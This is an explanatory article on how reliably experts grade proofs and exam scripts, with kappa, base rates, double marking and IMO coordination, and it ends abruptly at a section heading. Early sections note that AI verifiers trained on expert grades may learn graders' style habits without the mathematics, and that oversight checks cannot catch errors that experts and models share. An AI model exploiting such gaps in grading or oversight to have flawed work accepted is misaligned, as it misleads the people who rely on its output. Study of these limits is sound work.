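# How reliably can experts grade reasoning at or above their own level?

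## What grading a proof involves and how grading error is measured

Most of the reasoning that examiners, journal referees and mathematicians grade comes from authors who know less than they do, or about as much. AI systems now write mathematical proofs and other long arguments at the level of the experts who grade them, and sometimes above it. How often these experts disagree, consistently grade too high or too low, or overlook a mistake matters because companies train models on their grades and other people rely on them to decide what to believe.

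The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used expert grades to train a proof-writing model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how mathematical experts scored sample proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then trained a second model, a verifier, to predict these scores, rewarding it more the closer it came to the expert's score. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for the proof-writing model. If an expert passes a flawed proof, the verifier is rewarded for passing it too, and the proof-writing model learns that such proofs succeed. A verifier may also learn a grader's habits without learning the mathematics behind them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a model rewarded for matching the verdicts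 in a collection of graded proofs. The paper suggests that the model improved mainly by spotting faults of style, such as missing justifications, and by calibrating its verdicts better, with little gain in reasoning about the content.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) recount in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that five mathematicians published a version they had checked and digested the same day, and that the result entered the literature within weeks. For people outside the field, the judgement of those five was the main reason to accept the result. Experts who can check such a proof are scarce, and models can produce candidate proofs faster than experts can review them.

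### What a judge does with a proof

A proof is an argument that derives a mathematical statement from accepted starting points. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes a strict standard from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane: a proof is rigorous if it is, or could be, written as a sequence of inferences from the standard axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. Few proofs are written this way, except those meant for a computer to check. Ordinary proofs mix prose with formulas and skip steps the author expects a competent reader to supply.

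To grade a proof, the judge follows each step, checks that the theorems the author cites exist and that their conditions hold in the case at hand, and decides whether each step the author skipped is routine or hides a real gap. The judge has to do this even when the conclusion is true, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory. Seven of them began by checking the structure, meaning what the argument assumed and which technique it used, before going line by line. Weber counted 225 moments at which a reader met a claim open to challenge. Readers accepted the claim immediately and without comment in 122 of these, rejected it in 20, and could not decide in 6. The other 77 took some work. Readers built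 a small proof of the missing step in 15 cases, relied on an informal argument in 33, and accepted a general claim after trying examples in 19, including two where they tried only one example. None of the eight specialised in number theory and none spent more than twenty minutes on an argument, so a referee with weeks available may well behave differently.

Weber presented one five-line argument as a student's. It aims to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It states that n·n = 3x and concludes directly that 3 divides n, omitting the standard theorem that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians saw the gap, but they disagreed about whether the student was entitled to leave the theorem out. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one declined to judge, because they did not know whether the student's class had already established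 the theorem.

Stating the grading standard can narrow that kind of disagreement. The instructions in *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents on research problems, define a correct solution as one with "no substantive mathematical error or unresolved gap". For a second batch of problems, a solution that needed only minor revision, such as a corrected citation, also passed. Graders must still decide what counts as "substantive" or "minor", and at the research frontier even leading experts can disagree about whether a gap exists. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) examines the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. Peter Scholze, a prominent number theorist, says he found a gap, while Mochizuki and his close colleagues stand by the proof. Publication in a journal did not end the dispute,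 and counting expert opinions cannot end it if the two sides disagree about who is expert enough to be counted.

Longer proofs are harder to grade. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, treat a reader's confidence in a whole proof as the product of the reader's confidence in each step. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps should then be only about 37% sure of the whole proof. To be 95% sure of the whole, the judge would need to be about 99.95% sure of each step. The rule treats the steps as independent and does not account for how many errors an author could easily repair, but it helps explain why few people read long proofs purely line by line. Some of the mathematicians in the study trusted the journal, and some broke a proof into blocks and asked whether the main idea of each would work. One said that he does not always check how every step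 follows, even as a referee.

### Noise, bias and missed errors

Noise is variation between grades given to the same work, whether by different judges or by one judge on different occasions. *Introduction to the concept of reliability* (2013), a guide from England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, notes that one marker may be more lenient than another, and that the same marker may be more lenient today than tomorrow. Regrading the same work reveals noise, and averaging several judges' grades reduces it. Ofqual also notes that specialists use "reliability" to mean only this repeatability. In everyday speech, a reliable grade is one that people can rely on, which requires more than repeatability because work can get the same wrong grade every time.

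Bias is a consistent error in one direction. A judge may be severe on everybody, or may favour fluent writing or a respected name. Averaging grades does not remove a bias that all the judges share. In the interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians' evaluations of identical arguments changed depending on who they were told had written them. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would presume that an odd step in a student's proof was wrong, but would try harder to make sense of one in a colleague's. This is a reasonable way to save time, because students do hand in more bad proofs. It is less clear how the habit affects grading when the author is a machine that writes like a colleague but may not make the mistakes a colleague would.

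Missed errors are flaws that a judge fails to notice. A judge who misses errors may still be consistent and favour nobody. Regrading then produces the same wrong grade, so the problem can't be detected from the grades alone. To find missed errors, an investigator needs the truth from another source, such as an error planted on purpose or a later refutation. Examination boards use a weaker substitute, a definitive mark that senior examiners set in advance.

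A single summary figure can leave out the size and direction of a marker's errors. Tom Bramley, writing in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007), gives an invented example of a marker who grades 90 answers, each worth up to three marks, for which the exam board already has correct marks. The marker gives the correct mark 70 times, or 78%. Of the 20 wrong marks, 14 are too low and 6 too high, and the marker is too severe by about 0.12 marks on average. Four of the 20 are wrong by two marks or more. Correlation, another common summary, is an even worse measure of accuracy, because a marker who always gave exactly one mark too many would correlate perfectly with the correct marks without ever matching them.

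### Agreement rate, kappa and weighted kappa

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same grade. Researchers often report it because they can calculate it without knowing the correct grade, but for the same reason it cannot establish that the judges are right. Bramley would use "accuracy" only when the correct mark is known, and "agreement" otherwise.

Suppose two judges each grade 85% of a set of proofs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74.5% of the proofs (72.25% where both are right and 2.25% where both are wrong). If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every proof but still grade 15% of them incorrectly.

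Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum for their error rate. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a proof, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Judges who disagree on 30% of proofs are wrong at least 15% of the time on average, and possibly far more. This minimum assumes a single standard of proof, which does not always exist. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians were divided over whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one were proofs, and were well aware that colleagues might disagree with them.

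Judges can also agree by luck, especially when they give nearly everything the same grade. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the agreement rate, and C is the rate expected if each judge kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges grade 100 proofs and each passes 50, with 45 passes and 45 fails in common. They agree on 90% of the proofs, and chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. They then grade a harder batch of 100, and each passes only 10, with 5 passes and 85 fails in common. They again agree on 90%, but chance would now give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The lower kappa reflects real disagreement, since both judges passed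 only five of the 15 proofs that at least one of them passed.

Many marking scales have more than two grades, and on these a small disagreement matters less than a large one. Weighted kappa accounts for this by assigning each disagreement a penalty. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two grades, so a disagreement of one grade counts as 1 and a disagreement of two grades counts as 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the total observed penalty divided by the total penalty expected by chance.

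In a hypothetical example, two pairs of judges use DeepSeek's three grades on 100 proofs, and each judge calls 40 fatally flawed, 20 sound with minor errors and 40 complete. A one-grade disagreement carries a penalty of 1 and a two-grade disagreement a penalty of 4. By chance alone, a pair would be expected to disagree by one grade on 32 proofs and by two grades on another 32, for a total penalty of 32 + 128 = 160. Both pairs actually disagree on 20 proofs, but the first pair always differs by one grade, for a total penalty of 20, while the second is always split between "complete" and "fatally flawed", for a total of 80.

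| | Every disagreement is one grade | Every disagreement is two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the quadratic version to score AI graders on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where each problem is worth seven points.

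Bramley criticizes kappa in the Cambridge Assessment article, arguing that nobody running an examination cares whether markers beat chance, only how far they fall short of perfection. He adds that kappa changes with the mix of grades, as when it fell from 0.80 to 0.44 above. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the mix was similar, and labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" rest on convention. Kappa also can't detect errors that judges share, so two judges who pass the same flawed proofs and agree on all the others get a perfect kappa of 1.

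### False acceptance, false rejection and the base rate

When we know from another source whether each argument is correct, we can measure two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed arguments that the judge grades as correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct arguments that the judge grades as flawed. One of Weber's mathematicians seems to have falsely rejected a proof because its first three lines were awkward, while the other seven accepted it.

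How far a reader can trust a particular acceptance depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of submitted arguments that are correct. For example, a judge might grade 1,000 proofs, accepting 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | 100 of the 1,000 are correct | 600 of the 1,000 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 95 | 570 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 90 | 40 |
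| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 95 / 185 = 51% | 570 / 610 = 93% |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. In the first, an accepted proof has only about an even chance of being correct, because the tenth of wrong proofs that the judge accepts is nearly as many as all the correct proofs. If only 10 of the 1,000 proofs were correct, fewer than one in eleven accepted proofs would be correct.

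Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such conditions. When 100 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge gets 905 verdicts right, but a judge who rejected everything unread would get 900. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, raise the same objection to using accuracy to measure AI verifiers that screen candidate solutions to hard problems. They prefer to cap the false rejection rate at a low level, such as 5%, and then reject as many wrong candidates as possible. They measure how many candidates a human expert must read for each valid one found. For the judge in the table, that number is about 1.9 when a tenth of the proofs are correct and 1.07 when six tenths are. Their approach suits a search for rare discoveries, where losing a valid proof is a serious setback and experts will read whatever passes. False acceptances are a greater concern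 when the grades are used as training rewards with no further check.

A second judge helps a great deal if the two judges make mistakes independently. When both must accept a proof, about 90 of the 100 correct proofs pass and only 9 of the 900 wrong ones do, so 91% of the accepted proofs are correct. If the second judge accepts the same proofs as the first, the figure stays at 51%.

The example also holds the false acceptance rate fixed at 10%, which is optimistic. A better model gets a larger share of proofs right, but its errors are likely to be harder to see. Shao and colleagues found that grading by hand took longer as problems got harder and errors subtler. If 600 of 1,000 proofs are correct and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 78% of the proofs it accepts are correct, compared with 93% at the 10% rate. An error rate measured on students' work may therefore be a poor predictor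 of the same judge's performance on a strong model's proofs.

### Two expectations about checking and producing

There are two opposing expectations about how fast a judge's error rate rises as the work approaches and then passes the judge's own level.

One view is that checking a proof is easier than finding one. The author has to search through many approaches, most of which fail, while the reader has only one attempt to examine. For example, anyone can confirm a factorisation that took a computer months to discover by multiplying the factors. Nie and colleagues suggest that a similar difference exists within checking, because a judge has to search the whole text to find an error but only has to look at one spot to assess an error that someone else has pointed out. If this view is right, experts should be able to grade work well above anything they could write.

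The opposing view is that judging a proof takes much the same skill as producing one. Authors leave out steps, and a reader who fills them in has to prove them. The fifteen small proofs that Weber's mathematicians built were easy, but a missing step in a research paper may be as hard as a problem the judge has never managed to solve. The judge can then trust the author or reject the proof, but in either case hasn't checked it. Familiarity with the field also matters. One of Weber's analysts said that he could sense whether an argument in analysis would work, but that in number theory he would have to check every step logically because he did not trust his intuition there. On this view, grading should get worse at about the point where the judge could no longer have written the proof.

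How easily a proof can be checked depends largely on how its author has written it. A short test can confirm the factorisation, but there is no such test for a proof in ordinary prose. The difficulty also depends on the verdict. A judge needs only one fatal error to reject a proof, but to accept it the judge must be confident that it has none, including in the steps the author left out. The view that checking is easy is thus most plausible for rejections and for proofs that spell everything out. Shao and colleagues hold that, even in machines, training has to create the advantage of checking and then maintain it as the proof-writing model improves.

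Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Many of these methods try to give the person an easier task than the original one. At DeepSeek, for instance, the verifier produced several critiques of each proof, and human graders reviewed the problems it had flagged, which the team found easier than looking for problems from scratch. This helps only with errors that at least one critique mentions. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the human graders with an automated version of the same procedure and tested its labels against expert judgement. That test could not detect errors that both the experts and the models missed.

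## Marking school examinations and student proofs

If checking reasoning is easier than producing it, checking should be easiest when the judge knows far more than the author. School examiners know far more about the subject than the candidates do, and they usually have a list of acceptable answers. Judges of harder work are unlikely to be more consistent than examiners marking school mathematics.

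In 1913 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of one pupil's geometry exam answers to high-school mathematics teachers. More than 100 teachers marked them, and their marks out of 100 ranged from below 30 to above 90. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, recount that the pair had already found wide variation in the marking of English and expected mathematics to be more consistent, but the mathematics marks varied even more.

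Starch and Elliott suspected that some teachers had penalised the script's poor appearance while others ignored it. They also thought that teachers from stronger and weaker schools might expect different things of a pupil. Either explanation could produce different marks even if every teacher found the same mistakes in the geometry. The teachers had no common marking scheme, so each had to decide what a mark of 70 meant and whether neatness counted.

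### How examination boards in England check their markers

Examination boards in England now monitor markers while they work. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, describes the main method, seeding. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some candidates' answers and set a definitive mark for each. The boards then mix these seeds into each marker's on-screen queue, where they typically make up about 5% of the work. Markers do not know which answers are seeds and cannot see the definitive marks. If a marker's mark differs from the definitive mark by more than a set tolerance, the board may provide guidance or retraining, or stop them from marking. The candidate receives the definitive mark whatever mark the marker gave.

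Seeding produces millions of blind marks that can be compared with reference marks. Rhead and colleagues list about 2.2 million marks given to physics seeds in 2015. Of these, 94.7% matched the definitive mark exactly, and only 0.6% missed it by two marks or more. The errors were split almost evenly between marks that were too low (2.7% of all marks) and too high (2.6%). By contrast, Dickens reports in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds* that English markers gave a question the definitive mark only about half the time.

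Part of this gap comes from the number of marks each question carries. A marker has far more ways to miss the definitive mark on a 20-mark essay than on a one-mark calculation, and Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement fell steeply as questions carried more marks. However, the typical size of a miss grew roughly in proportion to the marks available, so high-mark questions were marked about as precisely as low-mark ones relative to their maximum marks.

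Long questions still make a whole paper less reliable, because a paper has room for fewer of them and the errors have less chance to cancel. Consider two invented 80-mark papers, one with 40 questions of 2 marks each and the other with 4 questions of 20 marks each. Suppose the marking error on every question has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 10% of the question's marks, and the errors are independent. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up. The first paper has a total variance of 40 × 0.2² = 1.6, so its standard deviation is about 1.3 marks. The second has a total variance of 4 × 2² = 16, so its standard deviation is 4 marks.

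Rhead and colleagues use the same addition to estimate how often markers' errors change a grade. They assume the total error follows a bell curve and calculate the chance that a script keeps the same grade. The results for the invented papers, with grades ten marks wide, are as follows.

| | 40 questions of 2 marks | 4 questions of 20 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the marking error | 1.3 marks | 4 marks |
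| Chance of the definitive grade, script in the middle of a grade | over 99.9% | 79% |
| Chance of the definitive grade, script one mark above a boundary | 79% | 59% |

The calculation depends on errors being independent from one question to the next. Exam boards make this more likely by sending different questions from the same script to different markers. If one consistently severe marker graded the whole script, the errors would add up instead of cancelling.

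### How often candidates get the definitive grade

An update to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira applies this method to 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 examinations, nearly all of them on seeds. These were GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16, and AS and A levels, which older pupils take. The averages below are for single papers, and a candidate usually sits several papers in each subject.

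| Subject | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 86.1% |
| Physics | 80.5% |
| Psychology | 64.0% |
| English language | 51.5% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |

Mathematics papers consist mostly of short questions with an objectively correct answer, whereas two competent readers can apply the same marking scheme to an English literature essay and reach different marks. A small marking error is also more likely to change a candidate's grade when a paper fails to spread candidates out, because the grade boundaries then lie close together.

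These figures therefore measure the design of an examination as well as the skill of its markers. Dickens cites a figure of just over 62% for history from the 2016 report, compared with 51% for 2017. Yet Rhead and colleagues found that agreement on six-mark questions, including those in history, was stable from 2013 to 2017. The earlier report simulated the distribution of candidates' marks, while the later one used the real distributions, and many of the examinations changed between the two. Either change could lower the figure without marking getting worse.

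Errors cancel further when a board combines several papers into a final grade. For whole qualifications, the chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 52% in English language and literature to 96% in mathematics. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95% in every qualification.

After newspapers concluded that nearly half of some grades were wrong, Tes' *Need to know* (2018) reported Ofqual's position that a mark can differ from the definitive one, set by senior examiners, without being an error. If senior examiners give a sociology answer 18 out of 25, another examiner might be able to justify 17 or 19. Ofqual cannot tell such differences from bad marking from its data, because the boards record only one acceptable mark per answer. Rhead and colleagues add that when most markers settle on a different mark, the definitive mark itself may be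 the mistake. Ofqual's defence is reasonable for essays, but it doesn't help a candidate whose college place depends on which examiner read the script.

Mathematics is at the top of the table, the reverse of what Starch and Elliott found in 1913. *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts* also found extremely consistent marking in mathematics in 1994, and notably less consistency in English. Geometry was no less objective in 1913, but exam boards in England now split papers into small questions, give every marker the same scheme, and retrain or remove markers who stray from it. These arrangements probably explain much of the consistency in marking mathematics exams. A judge who grades a full proof without them may not be as consistent, even though the subject is mathematics.

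### Whether markers need experience

As part of Cambridge Assessment's Marking Expertise projects in the 2000s, Irenka Suto and Rita Nadas compared experienced examiners with graduates who had studied the subject at university but had never marked. They found little difference in accuracy between the two groups on GCSE mathematics and physics papers. For many of these questions, the marker only has to match the candidate's answer to the one in the mark scheme. Both groups knew the subject, so the result does not show that markers can do without subject knowledge.

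Boards can also adjust some markers' scores instead of replacing the markers. If a marker is consistently two marks too severe, the board can add two marks to each script. Such adjustments were common in English in 1994, and the study of that year's scripts found them valid. Meadows and Billington describe a more elaborate version, the many-facets Rasch model, which estimates the severity of each judge, the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate on a single scale. A score of 3 from one judge may, for instance, be equivalent to nearly a 5 from another. These estimates need many marks from each judge and some overlap in what the judges have marked. They can't correct for a marker who is severe on one script and lenient on the next.

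### What a second marker adds

Double marking addresses this remaining noise by having two people mark the same script. Its benefit follows from a simple model, which Meadows and Billington trace to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Each mark is the sum of a true score and a random error:

X = T + E

Reliability, in the technical sense, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences in T, meaning real differences between the scripts. Suppose that T accounts for 70% of the variance and one marker's errors for the other 30%, so that reliability is 0.70. Averaging two markers leaves the variance of T unchanged but halves the variance of the error, from 0.30 to 0.15. Reliability rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or about 0.82. The Spearman-Brown formula generalises this to any number of markers, k, who each have reliability r:

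reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A third marker would raise reliability only to 0.875, so each extra marker adds less than the one before. The formula also shows when several weaker markers can replace one better marker. If an experienced marker has a reliability of 0.80 and novices have 0.60 each, the average of three novices' marks has a reliability of about 0.82.

All of this assumes that the markers' errors are independent. But researchers estimate r from the correlation between markers, which includes any prejudice the markers share. Suppose that real quality accounts for 60% of the variance in marks, a shared preference for neat handwriting for 10%, and individual noise for 30%. Two markers would correlate at 0.70, and the formula would give 0.82 for their average, but quality would account for only 71% of the variance in that average. With an unlimited number of markers,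 quality would account for 86%, and the preference for neat handwriting would account for the rest. Similarly, if three novices all miss the same subtle error, averaging their marks does not correct for it, so they cannot replace an expert who would have seen it.

Reliability also depends on how much the scripts differ in quality. Meadows and Billington point out that an IQ test would be less reliable for a group of rocket scientists than for a random sample of adults, because the scientists differ less from one another. If the real variation in the example above fell by half, from 0.70 to 0.35, one marker's reliability would drop from 0.70 to 0.54, even if the marker were just as careful.

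Ofqual used real GCSE answers to estimate the benefit of double marking and found that it was small. Dickens reports that in English about one more pupil in 100 would get the definitive grade. Adding a third marker whenever the first two disagreed widely would raise this to about four in 100, but Ofqual estimated that this would require at least 2.5 times as many markers. On one 16-mark business studies question, a second marker lowered the chance of the definitive grade by about two percentage points. Independent noise alone does not easily explain this loss. Ordinary markers may have shared a view of the question that differed from the senior examiners' view. Averaging would then bring the mark closer to the ordinary markers' view and make it less likely to match the definitive mark.

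The rule for combining two marks can itself introduce bias. Some boards award the higher of the two marks unless they are too far apart. If each marker's error has a standard deviation of 4 marks, as on the essay paper above, this raises the result by up to about 2 marks on average. Other boards have a senior examiner mark second and use only that mark, which avoids this leniency but loses the benefit of averaging.

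Comparisons of blind and non-blind second marking have found that marks agree more closely when the second marker can see the first mark. The first mark acts as an anchor, and a second marker who is unsure has little reason to depart from it. Agreement then rises even though the second reading provides less information. High agreement between two judges is therefore good evidence of reliability only if neither knew the other's verdict.

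### Mathematicians grading students' proofs

University teachers who grade proofs also know far more than the students who wrote them, but they often have no detailed marking scheme and no definitive mark to compare theirs with. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four professors to score seven undergraduate proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. On five of the seven, the scores varied by at least 3 points. The range across four graders is wider than the typical gap between two of them. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range of 3 corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.6 points, which is still substantial on a ten-point scale.

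The professors in Moore's study largely agreed on what makes a proof good. They all put logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding first, and gave little weight to notation, layout or grammar when scoring. The hard part was judging how serious an error was and what it revealed about the student's thinking. Two professors can take off different amounts for the same mistake because one reads it as a slip and the other as a misunderstanding.

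In the interviews mentioned earlier, David Miller, Nicole Infante and Keith Weber had nine mathematicians judge identical arguments attributed to different authors. The arguments concerned three propositions typical of a first course on proof. One is that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then the last digit of n is 0, 4 or 6. The proof uses the fact that n must be even and checks the possible last digits. If n ends in 2 or 8, then n² + 1 ends in 5 and so is divisible by 5, which leaves 0, 4 and 6.

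The researchers wrote a complete proof of each proposition and a shorter one with some details missing. They showed the shorter proofs to nine mathematicians, first as a colleague's lecture material and later as a student's work. The mathematicians often gave full marks to the colleague's version and a different score to the student's. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, which reanalyses the interviews, quotes one mathematician who read the colleague's proof on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Five of the nine said the gaps were not much of a problem in a colleague's proof, and some liked them because students would have to fill them in.

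The design probably exaggerates the effect of the author's name. The colleague's version always came first, so the mathematicians were rereading the text when they judged the student's version. For two of the three propositions, they also saw the student's incomplete proof next to the complete one, which made the missing details easy to notice. Even so, the reasons they gave suggest that they applied a different standard because the author was a student. A lecturer leaves out a step to save time or to make the class think, but a student is supposed to show that they can supply it.

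Standards also differed when the author was always a student. One mathematician would take off about 10% for a correct proof that could be more elegant. Another was happy for proofs in an advanced course to have "some serious gaps" if they used the right idea. Three said they would forgive more in a timed examination than in homework. A student could get quite different scores from these mathematicians, even though none of them is misreading the mathematics.

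### Research mathematicians and a calculus argument

In the classroom studies, graders were partly judging a student's learning. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians the simpler question of whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the material was far below the level of their own research.

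Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, so a small panel's verdict would have depended partly on its mix of the two.

The mathematicians who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, since one bad step is enough to reject a proof. It also fits a broader claim in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, that mathematicians sometimes finish reading a proof without being fully convinced by it. When two experts disagree, the more confident one may simply be the one who found something to object to, and the objection still needs checking.

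Other evidence makes mathematicians look much more united. Weber and Czocher found that 94 mathematicians were divided over a visual and a computer-assisted argument but strongly agreed that more typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% the visual one. The two studies are compatible, because how much mathematicians disagree depends heavily on which arguments a researcher chooses. The same people will agree almost unanimously on a set of routine proofs but can split over a single argument with a debatable step, so neither study gives a general rate at which mathematicians disagree.

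Comparing proofs seems to produce more agreement than scoring them. *The role of authorial context* cites a study of comparative judgement, in which mathematicians saw student-written texts in pairs and picked the better of each pair. Their choices were highly consistent. This method avoids differences in severity, because judges can agree on which proof is better even when they disagree about whether either deserves to pass. But it can't replace a verdict on correctness, because the better of two proofs may still be wrong.

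### Differing standards and missed errors

Two graders may disagree because one missed a flaw, or because both noticed it and disagree about how much it matters. Showing the more lenient grader the objection helps to distinguish these cases, since a grader who missed the flaw should change their verdict, while one who applies a different standard should keep it.

Inglis and colleagues did something close to this when they showed mathematicians who had accepted the calculus argument a reason for rejecting it. Most still considered it valid, so most of the acceptances do not seem to have been oversights. The test is imperfect, since people may defend a verdict they have already given even when they privately see the problem. But the other evidence on short proofs tends to support the same conclusion. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that the argument about divisibility by 3 omitted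 a theorem, but they disagreed over whether the student could leave it out. In the interviews about authorship, all nine mathematicians could follow the incomplete proofs and judge their validity. In both cases the graders differed over how much an author has to write down.

Differing standards probably cause most of the disagreement over short elementary proofs, though no study in this group measures how much comes from standards and how much from oversight. Markers do overlook things even in simple work. About 5% of the physics marks differed from the definitive mark although most of the questions were short and fairly objective, and some of those differences must have been slips. Still, a judge is unlikely to miss an error in a five-line argument that they could have written in a minute.

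As proofs become longer and harder, missed errors are likely to become a larger problem relative to disagreement over standards, and the two problems need different remedies. A board can reduce disagreement over standards by telling graders in advance how many points to deduct for each omission, which is one reason detailed marking schemes tend to raise agreement. These instructions don't help when a grader fails to notice an omission.

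## Grading at mathematics olympiads

Mathematics olympiads combine a detailed marking scheme with a second reader who has a strong motive to find what the first one missed. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students in teams of up to six per country. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, with proofs. The problems are close to the graders' own level. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a grader's account of both contests, vEnhance (2025) reports normally feeling lucky to solve one of the hardest problems in the time the students get.

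### From script to final mark

The host country's organisers appoint the graders, called coordinators. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7. A chief coordinator directs the drafting of a marking scheme for each problem, and the jury of team leaders approves it before the contest. Leaders therefore can't shape the scheme around what their own students wrote, but the coordinators have to predict what students will write.

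Coordinators start by trying the problem themselves. In 2024 vEnhance worked on a problem about a snail that has to cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Each row except the first and last hides one monster, no two monsters share a column, and a snail that meets a monster goes back to the top. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that always suffices. The coordinators worked out what nearly every optimal strategy must look like, so they could define in advance two ideas worth a point each. One idea dealt with the easier case, where the snail can get past the first monster on either side, and the other with the harder case, where it can't. A first draft of the marking scheme took most of a day. Most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7 points. The 2025 scheme for another problem left out some mistakes that students later made.

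After the contest, each team's leader and deputy mark their own students' scripts, and coordinators mark the same scripts independently. This avoids the anchoring seen in school examinations when a second marker can see the first mark. But the marking is not blind, because the leader knows the student and the coordinators know the country. Students also write in their own languages, so the coordinators may depend on a translation from the leader, who hopes for a higher mark. vEnhance could follow many of the snail scripts from their diagrams, without reading the words. Scripts for the 2025 problem were harder to follow, because it mattered whether a student's claim was about some prime, all odd primes or all sufficiently large primes.

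The two sides then meet to agree on a score. The regulations ask leaders to secure fair scores that are consistent with the scheme. vEnhance explains that in practice leaders make the best honest case for their students, while coordinators try to treat every team alike. Leaders have good reason to argue over a single point. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the medal boundaries as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Three of the six British contestants scored 22, one point short of silver, and a fourth scored exactly 29, so a single point could have changed the medal of any of these four. Normally no more than half the contestants can win a medal, so a generous mark for one student can also keep another from winning one.

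Leaders and coordinators can correct different mistakes. A leader has only six scripts per problem to study, so they can find a valid argument in a muddled page that a coordinator with a hundred scripts has dismissed. Coordinators see many teams' attempts at the same problem, so they can notice when a leader asks for more marks than other students received for the same work. But if the coordinators miss a flaw, the only other person in the room who might have spotted it is the leader, and mentioning it would lower their own student's mark.

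Suppose that coordinators give 4,000 first marks, roughly the number at one IMO, and that 80 are too low and 80 too high. If leaders get three quarters of the low marks corrected and report a quarter of the high ones, 20 low marks and 60 high ones remain. In this invented example, the meetings halve the number of errors but introduce a bias towards leniency that the first marks did not have.

Because the coordinators come from the host country, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem act as coordinators for the host country's students. The problem captain, who heads the coordinators for that problem, helps them.

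If a leader and the coordinators cannot agree, first the problem captain and then the chief coordinator try to resolve the dispute. If they fail, the jury hears the chief coordinator's recommendation and decides by majority vote. The final decision therefore rests with other leaders, who have their own students in the contest and little reason to give a rival undeserved points. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) instead sends disputes to a separate committee. EGMO's *Appeal Committee* rules require the committee to follow the approved marking scheme unless the chair of the jury and the chief coordinator allow a change.

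In 2024 no dispute came close to reaching the jury, according to Imre Leader, who briefed that year's coordinators. That is weak evidence about how often marks changed at earlier stages. The regulations provide for a signed record of the agreed scores but not of the marks each side brought to the meeting, so the published scores can't show how often the first marks differed or how often a leader's argument changed a mark. If recorded, the two independent marks on each script would give an unusually good estimate of the noise in grading hard proofs.

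### Scales with a gap in the middle

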